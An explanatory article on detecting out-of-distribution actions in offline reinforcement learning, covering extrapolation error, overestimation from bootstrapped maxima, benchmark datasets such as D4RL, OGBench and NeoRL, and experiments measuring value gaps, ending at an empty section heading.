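# Detecting out-of-distribution actions in offline reinforcement learning

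## Offline reinforcement learning and the limits of logged data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns how to act from a fixed record of earlier actions and their results, without trying anything itself. In standard, online reinforcement learning, the agent acts, observes the consequences and adjusts its behavior many thousands of times. That is impractical where each trial is expensive or can hurt somebody. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as examples. These fields often have records of past behavior, and the hope is to learn a policy from them that does better than whoever produced the records.

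A log contains results only for the actions that were taken. Training still assigns a value to every action the agent could take, and that value is a guess when the log has no evidence for it. Researchers call an action out-of-distribution (OOD) if the data do not cover it in a given state. Agents trained offline tend to overestimate the value of these actions and then choose them, so much of the field's work goes into detecting, forbidding or penalizing them.

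### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. For some weeks, human operators steer it by remote control while a computer logs every movement. The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one instant: the joint angles, the grip and the position of the cup. The *action* $a$ is the command sent to the motors, say seven numbers, one per joint. The *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the step. Here it is 1 when the cup lands on the shelf, which ends the episode, and 0 at every other step. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards; with $\gamma = 0.99$, a success 50 steps away counts for about 0.6.

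A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives a probability distribution over actions for each state. The policy (or mixture of policies) that produced the log is the *behavior policy*. Here it is the operators' habits, which nobody has written down as a formula. The policy being trained is the *learned policy*. The log is a list of transitions $(s, a, r, s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. The standard theory assumes a Markov decision process, meaning that the probability distribution of $s'$ depends only on $s$ and $a$.

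Most methods in this area learn a *Q-value*, written $Q^\pi(s,a)$: the expected sum of discounted rewards after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following policy $\pi$ from then on. Q-values at successive steps have to agree with each other:

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s',\,a'\sim\pi}\left[Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Training turns this equation into an update rule. A neural network, the *critic*, starts with arbitrary estimates. For each logged transition, the algorithm computes the right-hand side using the critic's current estimate at $s'$. The result is the *Bellman target*, and the algorithm moves $Q(s,a)$ slightly towards it. Suppose the operator moved the arm a little to the left, no reward followed, and the critic's estimate for the next action is 0.8. The target is then $0 + 0.99 \times 0.8 = 0.792$, so a current estimate of 0.6 increases. Training the critic on targets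 that contain its own estimates is called *bootstrapping*. Levine and colleagues explain that the estimates converge to the true Q-values if the update is applied exactly and repeatedly to every state and action. With logged data, however, the algorithm can update only the state-action pairs in the log.

### The next action inside the target

The log supplies the reward $r$ and next state $s'$ in the target, but not the next action $a'$, which depends on the policy under evaluation. Methods differ in how they choose $a'$.

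Q-learning takes whichever action the critic currently rates highest. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard loss, the average squared gap between the critic's estimate and the target $y$. In slightly different notation it is

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl(y_i - Q_\theta(s_i,a_i)\bigr)^2, \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{\theta'}(s'_i,a')$$

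where $N$ is the number of logged transitions, $\theta$ stands for the critic's parameters and $\theta'$ for a slowly updated copy that keeps training stable. The maximum runs over all actions the motors accept, whether or not any operator ever tried them.

A computer can compare the critic's estimates for all eighteen positions of a joystick, but not for every combination of seven continuous motor commands. Actor-critic methods therefore train a second network, the *actor*, to output an action that the critic rates highly. The algorithm updates the actor's parameters along the gradient of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ to increase the critic's estimate, and the Bellman target then uses the actor's action at $s'$. Two common algorithms of this family are deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), whose actor outputs a single action per state, and soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor outputs a distribution.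 Both, like Q-learning, choose $a'$ using the critic's estimates, without constraining it to resemble the logged actions.

Now suppose that at $s'$ every operator moved the arm slowly, and that the critic rates those slow movements at about 0.8. For a fast swing that no operator tried, the network happens to output 1.3. No true value can exceed 1 in this task, since an episode contains at most one reward of 1, but the maximum picks the swing anyway. The target becomes $0.99 \times 1.3 = 1.287$ where it should have been about 0.79, and the mistake has entered the estimate of a perfectly ordinary logged movement. (Why such mistakes lean upwards and accumulate is a longer story.)

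### What an online learner finds out

An online agent with the same critic would soon try the swing. The cup would fall, a transition with no reward would enter the data, and later updates would lower the estimate. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) points out that overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions can be useful online, because it leads the agent to collect data where its estimates are poor. The paper uses the term *extrapolation error* for the error in the Q-values of state-action pairs that the data do not adequately contain. With a fixed dataset, nothing corrects this error. The log contains no swing, so there is no transition to lower the 1.3 estimate, and longer training only replays the same slow movements.

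*Off-policy* learning falls between the online and offline settings and is easy to confuse with both. Off-policy algorithms such as DDPG and SAC store their experience in a replay buffer and keep learning from data that older versions of the policy collected. In ordinary use, the newest policy also keeps adding its own experience to the buffer, whereas offline training uses a fixed buffer. These algorithms may therefore not work on an arbitrary log, even though their targets do not depend on which policy chose the logged action.

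Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, to test how learning from another agent's data affects performance. They trained two DDPG agents simultaneously for a million steps. One agent acted in the simulator and stored every transition in a buffer. The other never acted, and both learned from that buffer. The passive agent did much worse in every trial, and its value estimates diverged while the active agent's stayed stable. Both agents used the same algorithm and data, so a shortage of data cannot explain the gap. The difference was that the buffer recorded only the active agent's actions and their consequences.

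### Behavior cloning

There is a way to learn from a log that avoids the problem entirely. *Behavior cloning* is plain supervised learning: it trains a policy to predict the logged action from the state, as an image classifier predicts a label. It uses no reward and no Q-value, so there is no maximum through which an overrated action could slip in. (A cloned policy can still output an action no operator took, for instance an average of two different ones, but a critic's error does not draw it there.)

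The drawback of cloning is that it reproduces the operators' clumsy episodes along with their good ones. A common remedy, often labelled BC-10%, clones only the tenth of the episodes with the highest return, but it still copies whole episodes. Offline reinforcement learning also aims to combine parts of different episodes, which *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) calls *stitching*. If some trajectories lead from A to B and others from B to C, an agent can combine them into a route from A to C that no logged trajectory follows in full. For the robot arm, one operator may be good at gripping and another at placing. Q-values make stitching possible because bootstrapping carries the value of a good placement back to the states in which a good grip ends. Bootstrapping is therefore the main advantage of offline training over imitation, although it also exposes training to guesses about untried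 actions.

### Unfamiliar actions and unfamiliar states

The fast swing is an unfamiliar action in a familiar state, because the operators often had the arm in that position but never swung it fast from there. An arm that has ended up behind the shelf is in an unfamiliar state, where the log has no data on any action.

The two problems arise at different times. In the loss above, every $s'$ comes from the dataset, so during training the critic evaluates only logged states, though possibly with actions nobody logged. The policy meets unfamiliar states when it runs on the real arm after training and moves it away from where the operators went. The problems are connected because an untried action can quickly lead to an unvisited state. Fujimoto and colleagues want a policy both to choose actions close to the data and to steer towards states in the data. They give priority to the choice of action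 because, without data near the chosen action, any estimate of where it leads may be arbitrarily poor.

Methods for detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) actions aim to identify unfamiliar actions in familiar states. They need a definition of which actions the log covers, and several competing definitions are in use. They also need a definition of a familiar state. When states are continuous, as with a robot's joint positions, the log may contain each exact state only once, with a single action. In practice, a state therefore counts as familiar if it resembles logged states.

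### D4RL and its scores

Most of the experimental evidence comes from simulators, because measuring a policy's actual return requires running it. D4RL, which Fu and colleagues released in 2020, provides fixed datasets for training and simulators for testing. Its best-known tasks involve making simulated robots run. The robots are Hopper, the two-legged Walker2d, and HalfCheetah, and D4RL includes several datasets of differing quality for each.

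| Dataset | Where the actions come from | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| random | a randomly initialized policy | 1 million |
| medium | one policy, trained online with SAC and stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything in the replay buffer up to the moment training reached the medium level | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | equal parts expert data and data from a weaker policy | 2 million |

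These datasets pose different problems for detecting OOD actions. The medium data cluster around the behavior of a single policy. Medium-replay is smaller and much more varied, since it contains the actions of many successive policies, most of them poor. Medium-expert combines two distinct behaviors. D4RL also includes harder domains, such as AntMaze, where a four-legged robot must reach a goal in a maze, and Adroit, where the data for controlling a simulated hand come from human demonstrations or from cloned and expert policies.

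The D4RL score puts all tasks on one scale:

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a reference expert gets 100, though they can fall outside that range. The Hopper expert, an SAC agent trained online, earned a return of 3,234. Behavior cloning on the medium data earned 924, a score of 29.0. Fu and colleagues also ran SAC on the fixed datasets, with no safeguard against OOD actions. Without online interaction, it did about as well as a random policy, scoring 0.8 on Hopper medium and −4.3 on HalfCheetah medium, where cloning scored 36.1.

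D4RL scores measure only return, so they are indirect evidence about OOD actions. A policy can score well with unsupported actions that happen to work, or score badly while staying strictly inside the data. Researchers also tend to tune hyperparameters, and sometimes choose the best checkpoint, by running policies in the simulator. A hospital or factory with only logged data could not do this, so Fu and colleagues proposed tuning on some tasks and reporting results on others.

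Scores from different releases are not always comparable either. Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, call D4RL "still the default" benchmark, but its datasets depend on simulator software that nobody maintains any more. They regenerated many of the tasks on current software and found that behavior cloning scores 36.7 on a medium-sized AntMaze dataset where Fu and colleagues had reported 0.0. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method that lowers the values of actions outside the data, fell from 61.2 to 33.0. These changes come partly from a different maze implementation and new trajectories. Younis and colleagues also report the best checkpoint of each run, which they call optimistic. Their separate set of running tasks uses stronger experts (the HalfCheetah one earns 1.34 times the return of D4RL's), so a score of 100 there requires a higher return. An advantage of a few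 points between papers that used different releases is therefore little evidence that one method is better.

### Newer benchmarks

Papers from 2025 and 2026, such as Mao and colleagues', still report D4RL results, but many now add harder benchmarks or use them instead. One is *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024), designed for agents that must reach a given goal. It has 85 datasets, and its tasks include using a robot arm to stack cubes, open drawers and press buttons to solve a puzzle. Its longest maze takes about 3,000 steps, compared with about 400 for the longest D4RL AntMaze task. Park and colleagues also argue that AntMaze does not really test stitching, although Fu and colleagues introduced it for that purpose, and they built datasets of short trajectories that require an agent to combine up to eight of them. Other OGBench datasets consist of noisy random wandering, which is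 poor behavior but covers a wide range of states, so researchers can vary data quality separately from coverage.

For ordinary offline reinforcement learning, OGBench offers 410 single-task versions, each fixing one goal and relabeling the data with rewards for reaching it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) runs all its experiments on OGBench, including a standard set of 50 such tasks. When OGBench was released, its harder tasks left plenty of room for improvement. The best success rate among six goal-reaching methods fell from 68% with one cube to 40% with two, 4% with three and zero with four.

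The NeoRL benchmarks address a different complaint, that real logs are narrower than D4RL's because an operator running a plant does not explore. The first NeoRL used conservative policies and limited data, and it is still used, for example in *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026). *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) goes further with seven simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, water flow in a pipeline and control of a fusion reactor. Some have delayed effects or outside disturbances such as wind, and the fusion task provides only 2,000 training transitions. All the behavior policies are deterministic, so the log shows at most one action in any given state and every alternative is untested. Where a task has a safety limit, the data may contain no violations, so an agent has to respect the limit without any examples of crossing it.

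Gao and colleagues report that on most of these tasks, policies learned with current methods did not significantly outperform the behavior policy that produced the data. A newer method, presented in *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026), had the best result on four of the seven datasets. The strongest baseline was TD3+BC, an actor-critic algorithm that adds a behavior-cloning term to the actor's objective.

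## Why actions missing from the data get inflated values

SAC on fixed datasets and the passive Hopper agent failed too consistently to have just been unlucky. The usual explanation, that their critics overrate untried actions, has four premises:

- The log contains no results for an untried action, so no update corrects its Q-value directly.
- The error in that Q-value may go either way.
- The maximum in the Bellman target tends to pick actions whose errors are positive.
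- Bootstrapping copies the inflated value into the estimates of logged actions, and from there into the estimates for earlier steps.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives essentially this account. The account explains the inflated values well, but an agent can fail even when some of the four premises don't hold, and explaining the largest errors requires a further assumption about how neural networks generalize.

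### Where the errors come from

Fujimoto and colleagues trace extrapolation error to three related causes. With *absent data*, the log has no transitions near an action, so the action's estimate is whatever the network happens to output. *Model bias* affects logged actions too. If an action can have several outcomes, the critic averages over those in the log, and a small sample may not reflect the true odds. *Training mismatch* arises because the loss weights every transition equally. A movement that the operators made ten thousand times counts ten thousand times as much as one they made once, even if the learned policy prefers the rare one. Reweighting the loss towards the learned policy's actions helps only if the log contains some of them.

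None of these causes favors overestimates over underestimates. The upward lean comes from taking a maximum. Suppose that all $m$ actions in a state have the same true value $V$, that the errors in their estimates sum to zero, and that the mean squared error is $C > 0$. Under these conditions, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, prove that

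$$\max_a Q(s,a) \ge V + \sqrt{\frac{C}{m-1}}$$

With ten actions and $C = 1$, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 above the true value. This minimum occurs when nine actions are overrated by 1/3 and one is underrated by 3. Independent errors usually cause a larger overestimate. For example, the largest of ten independent normal errors with standard deviation 1 averages 1.54. The theorem assumes that all actions have the same true value. If one action is better than the rest by 5, errors of about 1 will rarely change which action has the highest estimate.

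Overestimation can also occur without noise. In another demonstration, van Hasselt and colleagues gave ten actions identical true values and fitted one polynomial per action to exact values at a handful of states. Each fit left out a different pair of neighboring states. The maximum of the ten curves lay above the true value almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial that passed through every given point made the bias worse, because it strayed further from the true value at the missing states.

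Online Q-learning has the same bias, but more experience can reduce it. For a small problem with $k$ actions and noisy rewards, *ADDQ* (2025) shows that the expected overestimation after $n$ episodes is at least of order $\sigma\sqrt{k \log k}/\sqrt{n}$, where $\sigma$ measures the noise. With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound is ten times smaller. An action missing from a fixed log never gets any samples, so nothing comparable reduces its error.

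### A worked example

Suppose every reward is zero, so every true Q-value is zero as well. The log contains one action in each state. There are ten unlogged actions, and the critic's estimate for each equals its estimate for the logged action plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $b$ be the average estimate for logged actions. The best of the ten unlogged actions looks better than the logged one by 1.54 on average, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the average target is $0.99(b + 1.54)$. (The logged action wins the maximum only if all ten errors are negative, which happens once in 1,024 states.)

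Starting from $b = 0$, the first round of updates raises the average to 1.52 and the second to 3.03. After 100 rounds it is about 97. It stops rising when

$$b = 0.99\,(b + 1.54), \qquad b = \frac{0.99 \times 1.54}{0.01} \approx 152$$

Errors with a typical size of 1 have produced a bias of 152 in an environment with no rewards. Most of this bias comes from the discount factor, because bootstrapping multiplies the one-step bias by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the multiplier is 9 and the bias settles at about 14.

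If the target uses only the logged action, the equation becomes $b = 0.99b$ and the bias is zero. The bias is also zero if the target uses one of the ten unlogged actions at random, because the errors average out. In this example, unlogged actions inflate the target only because the maximum selects among them.

### The role of generalization

The example also assumes that the critic generalizes, so that the estimates for unlogged actions rise along with the estimate for the logged one. In a table with a separate entry for each state and action, the unlogged estimates would stay at their starting values. No logged estimate could then settle above the largest of those starting values, which is typically just under 4 among 10,000 such errors, far below the 152 in the example.

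A neural network generalizes, so changing its parameters to raise one estimate changes others too. Let $x$ be a logged state-action pair, and let $x^*$ be the next state paired with the action that has the highest estimated value there. An update moves $Q(x)$ towards $r + \gamma Q(x^*)$. If raising $Q(x)$ by 1 also raises $Q(x^*)$ by more than $1/\gamma$, the target rises by more than the estimate does, so the gap between them grows and the values diverge. *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (Yue, Lu et al., 2023) calls this feedback *self-excitation*.

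In the worked example, the unlogged estimates rise by exactly as much as the logged one, so discounting makes the bias level off. If they rose by 1.02 for every 1, the product $0.99 \times 1.02$ would exceed 1 and the bias would grow without limit. The ratio can be much larger in real networks. In an illustration by Yue and colleagues, raising a plain network's output at one point raised it about 4.5 times as much at a distant point.

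They found that LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales the signals inside a network, keeps this influence local and can prevent divergence without constraining the policy. This makes it hard to blame divergence on untried actions alone, although their theory leaves out the slowly updated copy of the critic that most algorithms use. Stable values can still be wrong. According to *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), the actions a critic rates highest almost always lie at the edge of the permitted range, with or without LayerNorm, while the norm of logged actions averages only about 60–80% of the possible maximum.

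### Failure without bootstrapping

If the critic in the worked example trained on the observed returns, which are all zero, instead of bootstrapped targets, its estimates for logged actions would be correct. But a policy that chooses the highest-rated action would still choose an unlogged one in nearly every state. Bootstrapping explains the size of the bias, but the policy can choose badly even without bootstrapping.

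Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found similar results on Atari games. Like Fujimoto and colleagues, they used an active and a passive agent. When they trained the passive agent on targets computed entirely by the active agent's networks, it no longer overestimated values relative to the active agent, but it still failed to learn in all but the easiest games.

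Ostrovski and colleagues then started the passive agent as an exact copy of a trained agent and had it learn the value of that agent's behavior, using a target that did not take a maximum over actions. One version bootstrapped from the logged next action, and another used only observed returns. Both estimated the usual actions well and rare ones badly, and a policy that followed the estimates collapsed as before. They conclude that bootstrapping amplifies the problem but is not its root cause. Poor estimates for rarely taken actions are enough to cause the collapse if the policy eventually uses them to choose actions.

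The passive agents already used Double DQN, which van Hasselt and colleagues designed to reduce overestimation. One network selects the next action and a slightly older copy evaluates it. In the worked example, a fully independent second critic would remove the bias, because its error for the selected action would average zero. But the two copies in Double DQN are far from independent, because they are trained on the same log, with the same gaps. The passive agents still strongly overestimated some values in about 12 of 57 games.

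If repeated bootstrapping amplifies errors, doing less of it should help. In *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues estimated the behavior policy's Q-values using next actions from the log, then improved the policy once while keeping it close to the behavior policy. This scored 83.3 on Hopper medium, compared with 54.2 for an algorithm that used the same improvement rule but alternated between updating the critic and the policy.

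Brandfonbrener and colleagues give two reasons: the log contains few samples relevant to a policy that has moved away from it, and repeatedly optimizing against estimates from the same data exploits their errors each time. But the advantage of a single step depends on the data. The two methods tied on HalfCheetah medium-expert, and on HalfCheetah random the single step scored 6.9 against 16.3 for repeated optimization. Random data cover many actions, so later estimates are more reliable, and a single step from a random policy leaves a lot of room for improvement.

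### What a log determines exactly

Fujimoto and colleagues show what Q-learning computes from a log $\mathcal{B}$ when there are finitely many states and actions and the values are stored in a table instead of a network. They define a second decision process whose transition probabilities $p_{\mathcal{B}}$ are the logged frequencies. If an action led to $s'$ in seven of ten logged attempts, its probability of doing so is 0.7. An unlogged action ends the episode and gives a reward equal to the starting value of its table entry. Q-learning on the log converges to the optimal values of this second process, in which the reward for every unlogged action is arbitrary.

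For a policy $\pi$, let $Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ be its value in the second process and $p_M$ the true transition probabilities. The extrapolation error $\epsilon = Q^\pi - Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}$, which is negative for an overestimate, satisfies

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} (p_M - p_{\mathcal{B}})\Bigl(r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,Q^\pi_{\mathcal{B}}(s',a')\Bigr) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p_M \sum_{a'} \pi(a'|s')\,\epsilon(s',a')$$

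where both probabilities are for reaching $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$. The first term is the error introduced at this step by wrong transition frequencies. The second brings back discounted errors from later steps. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar decomposition for the gap to the optimal values, which also depends on how the optimal and learned policies differ.

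In a deterministic environment, a single logged transition reveals $p_M$ exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the log then gives a policy's value without error, for every possible reward function, if and only if the policy uses only logged state-action pairs. They call such a policy *batch-constrained*. (The condition about reward functions is there because, for one particular reward, an arbitrary starting value might happen to be right.)

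A batch-constrained policy takes only logged actions. Such a policy can start from any logged state if every next state in the log either ends the episode or has a logged action, as in complete trajectories. Q-learning converges to the best batch-constrained policy if the maximum in the target is only over actions logged at $s'$. From any logged state, that policy does at least as well as the behavior policy, and it can still combine parts of different trajectories.

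The guarantee fails when outcomes are random. Suppose a grip works half the time, and the only logged attempt succeeded. The success rate estimated from the log is then 1, even though the action is in the data. If the log has one attempt at each of ten such grips, at least one attempt will almost certainly have succeeded, and taking the maximum will select a grip that did. Choosing only among logged actions removes the error from missing actions but not this sampling error, and Fujimoto and colleagues note that removing it may take infinitely many samples.

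With continuous states, a strictly batch-constrained policy could do little except replay the log. Practical methods also allow actions similar to the logged ones, but the theorem does not cover this relaxation.

### How errors pass between steps

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, follow the error through successive rounds of Q-learning, without assuming a table. Let $\zeta_k(s,a)$ be the absolute difference between the estimate after round $k$ and the optimal Q-value. Let $\delta_k(s,a)$ be the *Bellman error*, the absolute difference between that estimate and the target it was supposed to match. If each action leads to a single next state $s'$, then

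$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \zeta_{k-1}(s',a')$$

The new estimate misses its target by the Bellman error $\delta_k$, and the target is wrong by at most the discount factor times the largest error among the next actions. With random transitions, this second error is averaged over next states. If the Bellman error were at most 0.01 for every state-action pair and the discount factor were 0.99, the total error would eventually be at most $0.01/(1-0.99) = 1$. But training reduces the Bellman error only for logged pairs, while the maximum is over all actions, so one badly estimated action at $s'$ is enough to make the bound useless.

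The inequality shows why restricting the target to well-covered actions helps: training can then reduce every error on the right-hand side. However, the restriction may exclude the best action. The inequality doesn't prove that values must become inflated, because it is only an upper limit and ignores the sign of the errors.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a grid in which the agent must go from the top-left corner to the bottom-left, while the behavior policy mostly heads for the bottom-right. Unrestricted updates spread large errors from rarely visited parts of the grid into well-visited ones. Evaluating only the behavior policy reduced this spread, but that policy was poor at reaching the goal. A target that allowed any sufficiently common action contained the errors with much less loss of performance.

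### Why more data of the same kind may not help

A larger log reduces sampling error for actions it already covers, but if it comes from the same behavior policy, it will have much the same gaps. For example, if the operators' speed commands in some state are normally distributed with standard deviation 0.1, a command more than 0.5 above their average would occur about once in 3.5 million commands.

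Kumar and colleagues found that SAC kept failing on expert HalfCheetah data even as they enlarged the dataset. Expert data is a particularly bad case because it contains few mistakes, so the critic has little evidence that other actions are worse. Ordinary actor-critic training degraded much less on data from a random policy, which gives every action a chance to appear.

Ostrovski and colleagues' Atari results also suggest that data coverage matters. The passive agent did better relative to the active agent when the active agent explored more. Its performance collapsed faster on a continuing stream of data from one fixed policy than on a fixed buffer collected by several successive policies, even though the stream kept supplying new samples. Enlarging the buffer mostly delayed the decline, and extra training updates made it worse. Replacing 10–20% of the training data with the passive agent's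 own experience substantially reduced the gap between the agents, and replacing half eliminated it.

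## Measuring inflated values and unsupported choices

Researchers can separately check the two claims in the explanation above, that the critic's estimates are too high and that the learned policy chooses actions the log does not cover. A low return confirms neither claim, since a policy can fail for other reasons. Researchers therefore take further measurements, and the ones that are easiest to take offline are the hardest to interpret.

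### What each diagnostic can show

The *value gap* is the difference between the critic's estimate and what the policy really earns. To measure it, a researcher starts the simulator in $n$ states, runs the learned policy $\pi$ from each, and adds up the discounted rewards $G_i$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(Q(s_i,\pi(s_i)) - G_i\bigr)$$

If the critic predicts an average return of 0.9 for the robot arm and the policy's actual average is 0.2, the gap is 0.7 and the critic clearly overrates the policy. The average doesn't show which action the error started from, because bootstrapping spreads it, and overestimates in some states can cancel underestimates in others. A useless policy can also have a gap of zero if the critic correctly predicts a return of zero. The main obstacle is that measuring the gap requires running the policy, which someone with only a log cannot do.

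The *flagged share* is the percentage of the policy's actions that a detector classifies as outside the data. Measuring it requires no simulator, but the result depends on the detector and its threshold. A detector that accepts the 95% most typical actions will flag about 5% of the behavior policy's own actions, so the baseline is about 5%. The detector may flag a rare action that an operator really took.

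*Distance to the nearest logged action* needs no threshold, but it needs a rule for which logged states count as similar. Measuring the distance to the action logged in the same state is simpler but can mislead. Suppose operators steer around an obstacle to the left (−1) half the time and to the right (+1) half the time. A policy that always goes right has an average squared distance of 2 from the logged actions, while a policy that drives straight into the obstacle (0) has an average of only 1. Distance to the nearest logged action ranks the two policies correctly, giving 0 for the policy that goes right and 1 for the policy that hits the obstacle.

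The *growth of Q-values during training* is easy to record. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$, no true value can exceed $r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 when $r_{\max}=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$. Any estimate above this limit must be wrong, though lower estimates may also be wrong.

Accurate value estimates for the logged actions do not guarantee a good policy, as a small example from Fujimoto and colleagues shows. An agent earns 1 for action $a_1$ in state $s_0$ and nothing otherwise. The log contains the optimal behavior: $a_1$ in $s_0$, which leads to $s_1$, then $a_0$ in $s_1$, which leads back to $s_0$. The learner estimates an action's value from logged uses of the same action in similar states. Because the log has only one use of each action, the learner gives each action the same value in both states. For $\gamma = 0.99$, it values $a_1$ at 50.3 and $a_0$ at 49.7, which is correct for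 the logged pairs. But the policy then also prefers $a_1$ in $s_1$, where the log has no example of it, so it repeats $a_1$ forever and stops earning rewards.

### DDPG on three Hopper datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues recorded returns, value estimates and actual values together in their 2018 Hopper tests. They trained DDPG agents on three kinds of data, including the concurrent data described earlier, without letting the agents interact with the environment.

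| Dataset | How they made it | What happened to the offline agent |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | A DDPG agent trained for a million steps with strong exploration noise (scale 0.5) and stored every transition. A new agent then learned from the complete buffer. | Highly unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | An active agent used weaker noise (scale 0.1), and both agents learned from its buffer as it grew. | Diverging estimates and a large performance gap in every trial |
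| Imitation | A trained DDPG agent acted as the expert and collected a million transitions for a new agent. | Rapidly diverging estimates and no successful learning |

They repeated each test with five random seeds. Every 5,000 steps, they ran the offline agent for ten episodes without exploration noise. To estimate its true value, they drew 100 state-action pairs from the buffer, ran an episode from each pair to the end under the current policy, and computed the discounted return. In all three tests, the offline agent did significantly worse than the agent that supplied the data. The paper plots the estimated and true values but does not give the gap as a number.

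The final-buffer test makes it harder to blame a narrow dataset, because the noise was large and the buffer included behavior from every stage of training. The imitation test rules out poor data as the cause, because Fujimoto and colleagues trained fifteen agents and used the best five as experts. They report that the offline agent soon moved to non-expert actions because its critic overrated them, but not how often it chose such actions.

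DDPG did learn offline in two much simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-joint arm. It trained on 5,000 steps of random actions. Fujimoto and colleagues attribute its success to the small state and action space, most of which a random policy can explore. DDPG can therefore learn from data it did not collect if the data cover enough of the task's states and actions.

### Negative returns and enormous estimates

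In the 2019 test where larger sets of expert HalfCheetah data did not help SAC, Kumar and colleagues recorded Q-values as well as returns. At every dataset size, the returns were negative while the Q-values became large and positive, which shows a serious overestimate. The exact gap can't be read from the curves because the paper plots Q-values on a logarithmic scale and returns on an ordinary one.

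The data were good enough to learn from. On D4RL's expert HalfCheetah dataset, behavior cloning scores 107.0 and SAC scores −1.9, according to the comparison in Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. That paper, which introduced CQL, also measures the value gap directly. For three Hopper datasets, it subtracts the policy's actual discounted return from the value that the algorithm predicted:

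| Method | medium | mixed (an early name for medium-replay) | medium-expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest estimate of 2 critics | 26 trillion | 15 million | 3.7 million |
| Lowest estimate of 20 critics | 885,000 | 2,470 | 24,050 |
| BEAR | 4.3 | 1,399 | 65.9 |
| CQL | −7.5 | −10.9 | −43.2 |

Taking the lowest of several estimates is a standard safeguard against overestimation. BEAR, the method from the 2019 paper, instead keeps the policy within the estimated support of the behavior policy. The largest gap in the table is about eight billion times the D4RL expert's return on Hopper, which is 3,234.

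Using more critics did not consistently reduce the gap. On the medium data, the gap was 438 million with four critics and 1.1 trillion with ten. The paper reports one number per combination and no measure of spread, so one diverging run could account for some of these differences.

CQL's gaps are negative because the method is designed to estimate below the true value. A variant that lowers estimates without also raising those of logged actions had a gap of −156.7 on the medium data, which is lower than it needed to be to avoid overestimation.

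### The tandem experiments

Comparing a prediction with a return can show that there is an error, but not what caused it. Ostrovski and colleagues designed their active and passive agents to isolate the cause. They call the arrangement *tandem* learning, after the bicycle on which both riders travel the same route but only the front rider steers. They modeled it on a 1963 psychology experiment by Held and Hein, in which two young animals received the same visual input but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed adequate vision.

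In the basic version, the two agents start with different random weights and train on identical batches in the same order. Training lasts 200 rounds, and the active agent takes a million steps in each. After every round, both agents play separately for evaluation. The tests in the previous section that started the passive agent as an exact copy of the active one used a second, *forked* version.

Ostrovski and colleagues found that the two critics tended to agree about the actions the active agent usually took and less about the others. After 100 million steps, the agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 Atari games. Only about 12 of those games showed the strong overestimation mentioned earlier, so departures from the usual behavior were widespread even without it. Even if the agents had disagreed in every state of those 12 games, they would still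 have disagreed in an average of more than 68% of states in the other 45.

The disagreement rate includes some supported actions, since the active agent's random exploration sometimes tried the alternatives. In some games, many choices also make little difference. In Pong, one of the few games where the passive agent did well, most actions can be undone, so the policy is somewhat robust to errors in its values.

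Ostrovski and colleagues also made the game occasionally ignore a command and repeat the previous one. This did not substantially change the gap between the agents, probably because it adds random outcomes without adding new choices to the data. On small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap, while deeper ones tended to increase it. They then let the passive Atari agent share some of the active agent's layers. The more layers it shared, the better it did, and when it trained only the final layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

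They read the benefit of sharing layers as indirect evidence that the network's generalization causes the gap between the passive and active agents. But sharing layers leaves the passive agent fewer ways to differ from a successful agent, so it would probably help under other explanations too. When they trained the passive network only to copy the active network's outputs, the gap shrank greatly but persisted in some games. In those games, the passive agent could fail even without learning from rewards or its own estimates.

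### Divergence and generalization

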